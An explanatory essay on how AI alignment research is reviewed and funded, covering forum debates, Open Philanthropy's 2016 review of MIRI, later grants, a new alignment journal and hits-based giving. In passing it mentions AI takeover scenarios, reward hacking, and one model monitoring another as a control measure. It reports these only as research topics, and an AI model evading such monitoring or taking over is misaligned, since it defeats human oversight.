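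Some authors wanted their posts to be criticised. When Adam Shimi asked for nominations in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Wentworth offered five of his own posts with the invitation "come at me bro". He wanted people to say if a post's whole framing was wrong, or if its claims were true but useless, and he wanted posts that survived this criticism to gain standing. Collman thought reviews of whole agendas could be efficient, but feared that they would push researchers towards directions that are easy to justify.

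The team published some reviews, including one of a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about how soon powerful AI might arrive. No official process had come of it two years later, in January 2023, when another appeal was posted, titled *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*. One researcher there doubted that extending the annual review to alignment would help. In this researcher's view, commenters on both forums were not very good at engaging with details, and the typical commenter did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

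Better reviews exist, but they are often private. A researcher in the same thread gave authors feedback directly and estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because a public review has to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. Giving feedback privately is a sensible use of an expert's time, but it means that the paper's funders don't learn about the problems the expert found.

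### Two arguments in the comments

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, posted a sceptical assessment of MIRI's highly reliable agent design on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had already received conflicting comments from colleagues, advisers and MIRI. He chose to publish an imperfect version, instead of revising it further, so that people outside that group could correct him.

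Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it, and estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Some people at MIRI had apparently examined Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections. Several readers might each have found a different flaw and judged it tolerable without knowing how many other flaws there were.

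Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that many of its problems would turn up in MIRI's approach too. Dewey agreed that researchers had put more work into MIRI's approach and into criticising it, but he still found Christiano's reasons easier to understand. The commenter replied that this could be another effect of too little criticism, because the case for an approach gets more complicated as its defenders answer objections.

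Dewey did not change his ranking in the thread. However, after a suggestion that machine learning researchers might share a blind spot, the commenter looked up who had advised Open Philanthropy, which a journal referee would have had no reason to do. All four technical advisers on a grant to MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. For a grant to OpenAI, the foundation did not seem to have consulted anyone similarly inclined to doubt the recipient, and two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. A reader who thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea agreed that its public write-up did not reflect well on the foundation.

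The worry about Christiano's approach had some basis, since he later moved on from iterated amplification, the research programme those ideas belonged to. But the early objection that Shah mentioned had not made him move on sooner, so more criticism might not have either.

The second argument took place in 2026 under *Returning to ARC*, in which Christiano put the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. A reader found this hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same post, that today's AI systems are not aligned with human intent, which seemed to mean the methods had already failed. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant nobody could use the methods to get competitive work from an AI system without the system taking over. Today's systems have not taken over, so in that sense the methods have not broken down, and he thought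 developers could push them much further.

That cleared up most of the reader's confusion, but the reader was still unsure what counted as an existing method. Christiano had sorted most current research into three kinds: shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. The reader thought most of what companies call alignment was just reinforcement learning on more and more tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and saw no technique in use that had a chance of scaling much further. Christiano said he counted adjusting those training tasks as an existing method, along with having one model monitor another. The reader accepted this classification but still thought such methods were a very weak plan for superhuman AI.

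Christiano kept his estimate, but the thread changed how a careful reader would interpret it. When someone else asked about an apparent contradiction in his figures, he explained that the other 70 to 80 percent was no "cakewalk", because even if existing methods were good enough in principle, developers might apply them badly and an AI takeover could still follow. The post already gives that warning in a footnote, but he defines "break down" only in the comments. A referee would probably have asked him to define it in the post.

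Whether a claim on a forum gets an answer depends on who feels like giving one. Christiano mentioned in the thread that ARC could not yet explain even its AlgZoo models, a set of very small neural networks, and that doing so would be a huge milestone. A reader then posted an AI-written summary of a private tool that supposedly explains several of them exactly, including one with 432 parameters. Nobody in the thread engaged with this claim. It may well be wrong, but a journal editor would have had to send it to a referee or reject it.

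### The charge of insularity

Critics argue that this system lets a small community judge its own work. Existing members influence who joins the Alignment Forum, and representatives of the main alignment organisations sit on the board that oversees it. Voters gain influence by writing things that earlier voters liked. The people who comment on a theorist's post are often friends or past, present or future colleagues, and some advise the funders. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken has little reason to spend years earning karma from people who accept it.

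Shared assumptions are hard to challenge on such a forum. One commenter on Christiano's 2026 post argued at length that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, what they meant and the circumstances, so no explanation of the system's computations could reveal whether it was aligned. This objection would undercut ARC's plan even if all of ARC's mathematics worked. Nobody replied to it directly, although Christiano answered many narrower questions. He may have run out of time, and he had conceded elsewhere in the thread that the account of how the mathematics links to things in the world was far from complete.

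Vocabulary is another barrier. When two researchers announced a new alignment journal in 2026, a commenter said the announcement read as if it were written for LessWrong, and listed phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" and "counterfactually positive impact". The editors replied that they were trying to address both LessWrong and the wider scientific community, and that the phrases were mostly how they tended to talk.

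The most damaging evidence concerns MIRI's contact with academics who study the same questions. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) conclude that no academic discipline had embraced MIRI's agenda or fully evaluated it. They observe that academic philosophers of decision theory mostly compare two established theories, causal and evidential, while MIRI's researchers worked almost entirely on a third, functional decision theory.

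They also found that the forums had not produced a clear statement of what the agenda was for. The arguments lay scattered across private conversations and several websites, and researchers disagreed about how the work was supposed to reduce risk. Rice and Manheim distinguished four possibilities:

- The research is useful to safety in some ways, without being the top priority.
- It removes confusion about reasoning and agency, and nobody can align advanced AI without that.
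- It will yield a theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up.
- It will yield a theory that can predict how any AI system will behave, including systems built by other methods.

The fourth account is far more ambitious than the first, so a result that counts as success on one account could count as failure on another. MIRI had published its agenda in 2014, and eight years later the research community was still arguing about what the programme should deliver.

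Gregory Lewis, a persistent critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a harsher conclusion in 2016. Open Philanthropy had made a great effort to understand MIRI's papers, with help from people who had worked with MIRI, and was unimpressed. Lewis argued that if even these reviewers lacked the background to see the papers' value, MIRI began to look more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

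### How defenders answer

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that outsiders did lack context, because the agenda rested on more than ten years of thought, including many abandoned approaches, and no textbook or course taught it. He accepted much of the blame for explaining it poorly. His answer is plausible, because a specialist in any field can make a sensible choice of problem that looks arbitrary to a newcomer. But any group can say the same about any unconvinced critic, so the answer is more credible if the group later persuades people it didn't train.

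Some ideas developed outside journals have reached academic research. MIRI helped to pose the problem of corrigibility, or how to build an AI system that lets people correct it, and academics at Berkeley later published on it. MIRI also presented a short version of logical induction at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces mainstream work on problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, partly to the early writings of MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The survey also includes AI control, which did well in LessWrong's annual review, among the field's main lines of work.

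Most of these successes are close to machine learning, and decision theory has a weaker record. Soares said in 2016 that MIRI's approach had drawn a lot of interest from professional decision theorists and told readers to expect more within months, but Rice and Manheim gave their verdict six years later. Dewey had talked to a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously, and he believed it was good philosophy that the profession had overlooked for social reasons. If so, academic neglect is weaker evidence against an idea than critics suppose.

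Journals and conferences can be insular too. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and counted collaborations within and between the two groups. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. The division is less sharp than these figures suggest, since 51 percent of those authors had keywords from both sides. Even so, peer review had not brought the two communities together.

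The data can't settle whether the forums are insular, because Roytburg and Miller included only conference papers, which leaves out most of what MIRI and ARC write, and compared safety with ethics rather than with decision theory or logic. The insularity of journals is also a poor excuse for insularity on a forum. A paper rejected by one clique can go to another journal with different referees, whereas alignment theorists have had few alternatives to the forums.

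### Preprints and a new journal

One easy remedy is to rewrite the best posts as papers and put them on arXiv, the preprint server where academics in these fields look for new work. Some researchers have urged their colleagues to do this. Rice and Manheim's paper began as a forum post by Rice, and in rewriting it they had to define terms that forum readers had taken for granted. A preprint is easier to find and cite than a forum post, but posting one doesn't get the work reviewed.

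MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, plan a new journal that will concentrate on theory and pay reviewers. It will open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and they hope it will eventually take about a month from submission to publication. Reviewers of an accepted paper will write a short guide to it, saying who should read it, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. *An alignment journal features and policies* adds that the editors will look for reviewers across the whole research community. Reviewers will stay anonymous until a paper is accepted, and the journal will then publish their names by default.

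A reviewer's guide of this kind would help a donor more than acceptance alone. Reviewers could use it to say that a theorem is correct but of doubtful relevance, which is roughly the situation with logical induction. But the journal may not cover the work that is hardest to judge. A commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy. The reply was that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal. Riedel has since said that the editors will go outside their comfort zone for a worthwhile manuscript if nobody would review it otherwise.

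## Expert reviews commissioned by a funder

A funder can pay experts to read a theorist's work, whereas forum users have no obligation to read it. The funder chooses the experts and the questions, so it can ask whether the research is worth supporting as well as whether the mathematics is right. The fullest public example is the review of MIRI that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016, when it was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

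### How the foundation reviewed MIRI

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five papers or results. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a program can reason about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute. This also helped exclude older papers that Christiano, by then an Open Philanthropy adviser, might have worked on.

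The other technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of the four advisers read each written paper. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

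Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The advisers then met for a day with Dewey; Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director.

Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) reproduces an email in which Beckstead explained that outside reviewers would assess the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. The advisers would assess progress on MIRI's own agenda and whether more results of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a professor can check a proof without having an opinion about AI risk.

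### What the reviewers thought

Overall, both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In their discussion, the advisers judged the combined output to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

The foundation published the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviews vary more than the overall verdict suggests.

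The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. It considers a program that will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of any real strength can't prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for a program to justify relying on proofs in the same system it uses itself. Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of levels inside a proof assistant, where each level uses a slightly stronger assumption to justify relying on the one below. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers who read the paper still doubted that practical AI systems would face this problem. One expected such systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

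Another paper was about predicting the results of computations whose answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof of a central lemma. Soares, a co-author, had not expected reviewers to find serious technical flaws. He admitted that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague posted clarifications. The foundation received the kind of review that good journal referees provide, including disagreement between them.

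The third paper, "Inductive Coherence", gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never add up to more than 1. An outside reviewer complained that the algorithm was extremely slow and that a user could not tell how far an early estimate was from its final value. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so having an algorithm at all was progress.

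An adviser's more basic objection was that a system could satisfy MIRI's definition and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. A system that misses a pattern, by contrast, can still be safe if it reports its uncertainty honestly.

### The twenty-year condition

The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, though some thought solutions could help. They agreed most strongly about one scenario. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years, this research was especially unlikely to be useful. ("Transformative" here means roughly as consequential as the Industrial Revolution.)

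Half of the 20 years have now passed, and the scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) reports that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. It also predicts that steady progress will keep producing more capable systems without any spectacular breakthrough. The AI agents that proved Mayer's theorems about sequences are also based on deep learning. In 2016 a supporter of MIRI could reasonably say that advanced AI might come from a quite different technique, but that position is much harder to defend now.

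However, the advisers' claim was conditional, and the arrival of powerful deep learning doesn't test whether the theory would be useless for it. Soares never expected anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers, but he argued that if a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. OpenAI gives another reason to fund some foundational research, which is that progress towards human-level AI may still depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. That is a good reason to fund such research as a hedge, but a much weaker reason to make agent foundations the main plan.

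### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It decided against the larger grant mainly because it had doubts about the research, and gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. That was about what it expected to give stronger academic groups in the field, and it chose the amount to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

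Much of that value lay outside the five papers. MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so, and it had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and the foundation wanted to compensate them.

The foundation also doubted its own judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI. If the pessimists were wrong, a grant could do a lot of good, because MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional sources.

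Open Philanthropy published its reasons partly for other donors who found MIRI hard to evaluate, so the decision mattered beyond the one grant. In MIRI's fundraiser that autumn, 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a target of $750,000. Gregory Lewis suspected that the review had made donors less enthusiastic. Soares worried that donors might be leaving the foundation to cover MIRI's costs, or reading the grant as a signal to give less. Donors in November and December made up the shortfall, so the review didn't cause a funding crisis, even if it reduced donations.

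### How much a poor review can show

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a funder could learn very little from a poor review.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a group has made real progress. Suppose also that the chance of poor reviews is 0.8 if it has and 0.9 if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of progress given poor reviews is

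(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

So the poor reviews would lower the funder's estimate by only three percentage points. A good review would raise it much more, from 0.5 to 0.67, because on the same numbers the chance of a good review is 0.2 with progress and 0.1 without.

Soares gave Beckstead probabilities for how outside reviewers would rate each paper. This was more useful than saying in advance that experts wouldn't understand the work, which any group could do to protect itself.

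| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft by Kosoy | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Proofs about similar programs | 10% | The outside reviewer admired it |
| Prediction with growing delays | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proof, the other thought it trivial |

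If the four verdicts were independent, these forecasts would imply about an even chance that no paper would get a good one. Soares was right that the overall reception would be unenthusiastic, but the clear success was a paper he had given only a 10 percent chance. This weakens the case for ignoring outside reviewers, because a specialist could recognise good work, though the right specialist was very hard to find.

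He had also given a chance of at least 40 percent to a paper on how players in a game can reason about one another. The foundation left it out because it didn't meet other criteria, so nobody reviewed the paper that MIRI thought outsiders would like best.

The foundation's form for outside reviewers asked how long someone else would need to get similar results. In comments written before the reviews, Yudkowsky argued that difficulty was the wrong thing to measure. He expected the methods that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores that would make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that". He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject.

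He may be right about simple ideas, since many good definitions look obvious once written down, but bad ones can too. If neither difficulty nor simplicity counts against the work, a donor needs some other sign that it is going well.

### What slow progress shows

The comparison with a graduate student covered only the work that the foundation had reviewed, so it is less damning than it sounds for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015. By Soares's count, MIRI put out ten papers directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The advisers' remark about supervision may be more telling, because several reviewers complained that MIRI used unfamiliar notation or overlooked existing methods, which a supervisor from the relevant field could have corrected early on.

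Slow progress is only slight evidence that a team is weak over a short period, but much stronger evidence over a long one. Suppose a strong team makes a breakthrough every three years on average and a weak one every fifteen, with breakthroughs arriving at random. The chance of seeing none in 18 months is 61 percent for the strong team and 90 percent for the weak one. A funder who started at even odds should then put the chance that the team is strong at 40 percent, falling to 17 percent after six years without a breakthrough.

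MIRI already had logical induction but had not yet written it up. According to MIRI (2016), the result grew directly out of two of the papers that reviewers had found unimportant. "Inductive Coherence" made probabilities consistent with logical relationships, and the paper on delays made them match observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The obvious ways to meet these two requirements conflicted, but logical induction meets both.

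Soares later explained that his team had taken less than a week to finish the proof in the paper on delays, but that he was impressed that his colleague Scott Garrabrant had noticed the conflict. One adviser had also noticed it, writing in an otherwise discouraging review of "Inductive Coherence" that the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas was perhaps more interesting than the paper and might lead to something more exciting.

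The breakthrough showed that MIRI's team could solve hard problems, so the slow output in the reviewed papers didn't prove that MIRI was stuck. But the breakthrough didn't show that those problems mattered, and the advisers doubted this as strongly as before.

### What would have been a better test

A better test would look for something that is likely if an agenda is working and unlikely if it isn't. The foundation could have made its review more informative by waiting a few months until logical induction was written up, since MIRI thought the earlier papers were not compelling on their own. It could also have given outside reviewers the two related papers together. Soares had predicted that a very strong theorist who read both would be at least a little excited.

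The foundation and MIRI also misunderstood each other about the evidence. Soares had told Beckstead that outside reviewers would probably dislike some of the papers. He meant that the papers showed little about MIRI's progress, but by his account the foundation took the remark as a warning about the outside reviewers and still relied on its advisers' opinions of the same papers.

Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered that many of his own ideas had come across quite differently from how he meant them. A reviewer could start by explaining the case for an agenda until the researchers agree that the explanation is right, and only then criticise it. This would have taken some of Dewey's 100 hours but probably saved many more.

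None of this would show whether the theory is useful. Dewey later suggested looking at existing AI systems to find that out. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, estimates which side will win without working through every possible continuation, so it already deals with logical uncertainty. Dewey wondered whether MIRI's theory could help explain how such a system might fail. If theorists used it to predict a failure that the system's engineers did not expect, and the failure then occurred, the result would be hard to attribute to luck or good presentation.

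Failing this test early would be less informative, because a young theory may not be ready to apply. A dated target would help reviewers judge early work. Soares had set MIRI the goal of developing, by 2020, a full theory of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He called this very ambitious, so missing it would not have been damning, but a funder could have agreed on easier intermediate goals with MIRI and asked outsiders whether it had met them.

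### Dewey's ten percent

In his 2017 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dewey used numbers to explain his doubts. He began with the best case for highly reliable agent design that he could construct from his conversations with MIRI. According to this argument, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and at some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic, so they should start with a satisfying account of good reasoning.

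Dewey accepted much of this, but thought such an account had only about a 25 percent chance of applying to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. Any practical system would have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

After considering how few AI researchers supported the agenda, he estimated about a 20 percent chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if relatively little other alignment research took place. But others were doing such research, and he thought that training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little, so he halved his estimate to about 10 percent.

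Dewey's appeal to the lack of supporters is the most debatable step in his argument, because he had blamed social barriers for philosophers' neglect of MIRI's decision theory. But for decision theory he could rely on conversations with the few who had studied it, and he knew of no good objections. He had no comparable evidence for the rest of highly reliable agent design.

He also thought that social barriers explained less in this case. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and praised one of them, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were dismissing MIRI as an outsider. AI researchers had also taken up some of MIRI's other ideas, including corrigibility.

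This reasoning is careful, but it depends heavily on four people. Dewey called the technical advisers' opinion probably the most important evidence on this point. As MIRI mentions, all four had recently written a paper together, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a different research agenda. That doesn't make them wrong, and Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI. But agreement among four people who share an approach is weaker evidence than agreement among four who reached the same conclusion independently. One adviser also admitted in their review that they were unsure which obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind, so some misunderstanding remained even among the advisers.

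Soares thought Dewey's summary of MIRI's case was fair, but revised its claim about small mistakes. He meant decisions that look minor early on and later make a system very hard to align. His example was the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares did not expect every bug to be catastrophic, and thought a flawed project would more probably fail to build advanced AI at all, or find that its system was obviously misaligned and have no idea how to fix it in time.

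Dewey had said he knew of no complete formal description of an AI system that had helped engineers, and Soares found this reasonable. But Soares thought probability theory was a clearer example of the kind of basic theory he had in mind, because it helps engineers understand why a method works. He wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about how useful such theory is in practice or had misunderstood each other. Another commenter offered a similar example from software, where programmers use a formal logic of time to state that a process waiting for a resource will eventually get it. They can check this property without describing the rest of the program. Dewey found the comparison interesting. It makes partial theories look more useful, though programmers can test their logic on existing programs.

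Dewey and one commenter also disagreed about what a 10 percent chance implies. Dewey's 10 percent was the chance that mature work would significantly help. He wanted enough research to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about paying for more. The commenter replied that if a topic had a 10 percent chance of being decisive for humanity's survival, everyone available should work on it. That premise is stronger than Dewey's estimate, and the same money and people could go to research that he thought had better odds.

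### One enthusiastic reviewer

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a general support grant of $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had earlier declined to give. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant earlier than planned for two main reasons. It had made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement, and it had received a very positive review of logical induction.

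The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this person as outstanding, as did at least one of the foundation's close advisers. Dewey had said he didn't know how many strong supporters among AI researchers it would take to change his mind. The reviewer was the first person the foundation had found with such strong qualifications who was this excited about MIRI's technical work.

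There is a good argument for giving this review a lot of weight. If most experts will be unimpressed whether or not the work is good, a qualified person's favorable opinion is more informative than another negative one. The reviewer was also judging a new and stronger result, so the earlier verdicts didn't contradict this one. And the foundation only needed to believe that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is a much lower standard than believing it would probably work.

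However, the value of one good review depends on how many people the funder asked. In the illustrative calculation, a good review from a single reviewer raised the estimated probability that the group had made progress from 0.5 to 0.67. If a funder instead asks twelve independent reviewers and hears only that at least one was enthusiastic, the estimate rises only to 0.56, because the chance of hearing this is 93 percent if the group has made progress and 72 percent if it hasn't. The foundation didn't say how many people it had approached about logical induction, and it described the reviewer's credentials but not the reviewer's arguments.

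The review also covered only technical quality, which the foundation had found difficult to judge. The foundation was still sceptical that the research was valuable for safety, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments. MIRI could spend a general support grant on anything it judged useful, so a favourable review of one theorem helped secure three years of funding for other work. For a grant of this size, it would have been reasonable to commission a second review from someone with similar qualifications and publish both reviewers' arguments.

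The foundation said that it would not normally make such a grant to a research group on this basis alone. The review added to an existing case, which included MIRI's early work on AI risk and its unusual perspective. The foundation also limited its influence by aiming to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, so MIRI still needed other donors to fund the rest. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the foundation usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's funding, partly to protect the organisation's independence.

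The renewal also settled a $1,000 bet that Lewis had made with Carl Shulman in 2016, at even odds, that the foundation's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. Lewis took some comfort in the thought that MIRI must be doing better than he had supposed, but the result was weak evidence of that, because the bet was about the funder's opinion, which had changed largely because of one reviewer.

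### Reviews since 2017

No funder seems to have published as detailed a review of a single alignment agenda since then. Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly two years after the first grant. When it gave MIRI more money in 2019, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and let a committee's pooled judgements set the amount. Later expert reviews mostly judge proposals or whole research fields.

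| Review | What the experts judge | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2016 review | Recent results from one group | Whether unfamiliar work will matter later |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Plans for new research | Whether the research succeeded |
| *Expert Survey* | Whole research areas | Whether a particular group is any good |

In the Alignment Project's first round, UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals after checking every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. Applicants therefore had a chance, which MIRI mostly lacked, to clear up misunderstandings before the experts judged their proposals. The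 same reviewers can also compare many projects, so one unusually harsh reviewer matters less. But a good plan can still produce poor research, which only another review at the end would catch.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas for importance and tractability, each out of 5, and multiplied the two scores. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25, based on nine ratings. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical work of this kind generally scored higher than theory.

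A donor should be careful about using such a ranking to reject theory. The formula multiplies importance by tractability and leaves out neglectedness, which was one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for supporting MIRI despite the poor reviews. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one that scores 3.5 and 4 gets 14, even if thousands of people already work on the second and nobody works on the first. Some scores also come from very few people, such as the four who rated tests of AI hacking ability.

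Funders also rank areas themselves. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists 21 kinds of technical safety research and marks which ones the funder favours and which must meet a high bar. Applicants can see these preferences before they spend weeks on a proposal, but the list isn't an independent opinion of the funder's priorities.

An independent organisation could provide one. The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate research in public, outside the journal system. However, in notes from an April 2026 workshop, The Unjournal (2026) records a broad reluctance to expand into technical AI safety. It also accepts that it will sometimes have to publish an evaluation by a single expert, so it faces the same shortage of reviewers that Open Philanthropy did.

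Participants considered asking an expert to spend about an hour on the claim that a conclusion most depends on, an approach that would suit alignment theory well. For logical induction, a funder could ask whether guarantees that hold only in the long run are useful for understanding a neural network with a fixed amount of computing time. More experts could answer this question than could review the whole paper, and their answers would address the doubt that remained after the enthusiastic review.

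## Betting on a small chance of a large success

Open Philanthropy could give MIRI $3.75 million despite its advisers' doubts because it did not need to believe that the research would probably succeed. This approach, called hits-based giving, means funding projects that will mostly fail and expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures.

### What the funder has to accept

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average should value them equally. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail, if the possible success was large enough.

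Karnofsky expected to find many of the best projects among ideas that most people reject, which meant giving up some ordinary precautions. Strong evidence for an idea usually appears after somebody has paid to explore it, so a funder who insists on evidence will usually fund ideas late. Karnofsky would worry if no expert at all agreed with him, but he was willing to side with a minority of them. He accepted that his staff could not always make a convincing case in writing. He also accepted that they would sometimes fund their friends, because the people whose judgement he valued most were often people he knew socially, and some were his housemates.

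The essay describes several safeguards that the foundation keeps. Staff ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and consider the best and worst outcomes a project could plausibly have. Someone at the foundation must understand the field deeply or trust someone who does. Staff also look for the best arguments against a grant, disclose personal connections to the decision-makers, and seek advice from colleagues without such connections.

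Outsiders can't see most of this. Staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other staff later turned these into public explanations, so that nobody would avoid a good idea because it was hard to explain. In August 2017, the foundation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. Karnofsky also wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought compromises among many people rarely produce an outstanding grant. These choices make sense for a funder looking for unpopular ideas, but they leave other donors with little besides results to judge it by. Karnofsky warned that a foundation working this way will often look overconfident and badly informed, and might actually be both.

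### Three historical successes

The case for accepting so much failure rests partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. American conservatives spent heavily on long-term projects to change the legal profession, though they could not predict whether the projects would work. Karnofsky chose these examples for the size of their effects and did not claim that all the effects were good.

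Karnofsky's case studies show that enormous successes happen, but not how often. He admits that he may have overlooked many failures, though he points out that each of these donors would probably have appeared on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes the case studies as cherry-picked. He had started with a book of a hundred philanthropic successes and later paid historians to check some of the stories. Those checks would catch exaggerated successes, but estimating a success rate would require a list of similar bets that includes the forgotten ones.

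The pill and the new crops were also easy to recognise as successes. If AI safety research prevents a disaster, nobody will see that disaster, so a donor may be unable to count even the successes.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose that each grant has a chance p of being a hit, and that the grants succeed or fail independently. The chance that n grants all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

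1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten grants that each have a 10 percent chance of success have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one hit. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky described such a portfolio as nine miserable failures and one huge hit. That is the average result, but more than a third of the time there will be no hit. A funder would need 22 grants for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, or 230 if each grant had only a 1 percent chance.

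Suppose an optimist thinks each grant has a 10 percent chance of a large success and a pessimist thinks it has a 1 percent chance. If every grant fails, evidence for the pessimist's view builds up, but more slowly than one might expect.

| Number of grants | Chance of at least one hit, if p = 10% | Chance of at least one hit, if p = 1% | How far a run of failures favours the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
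| 10 | 65% | 10% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 117 to 1 |

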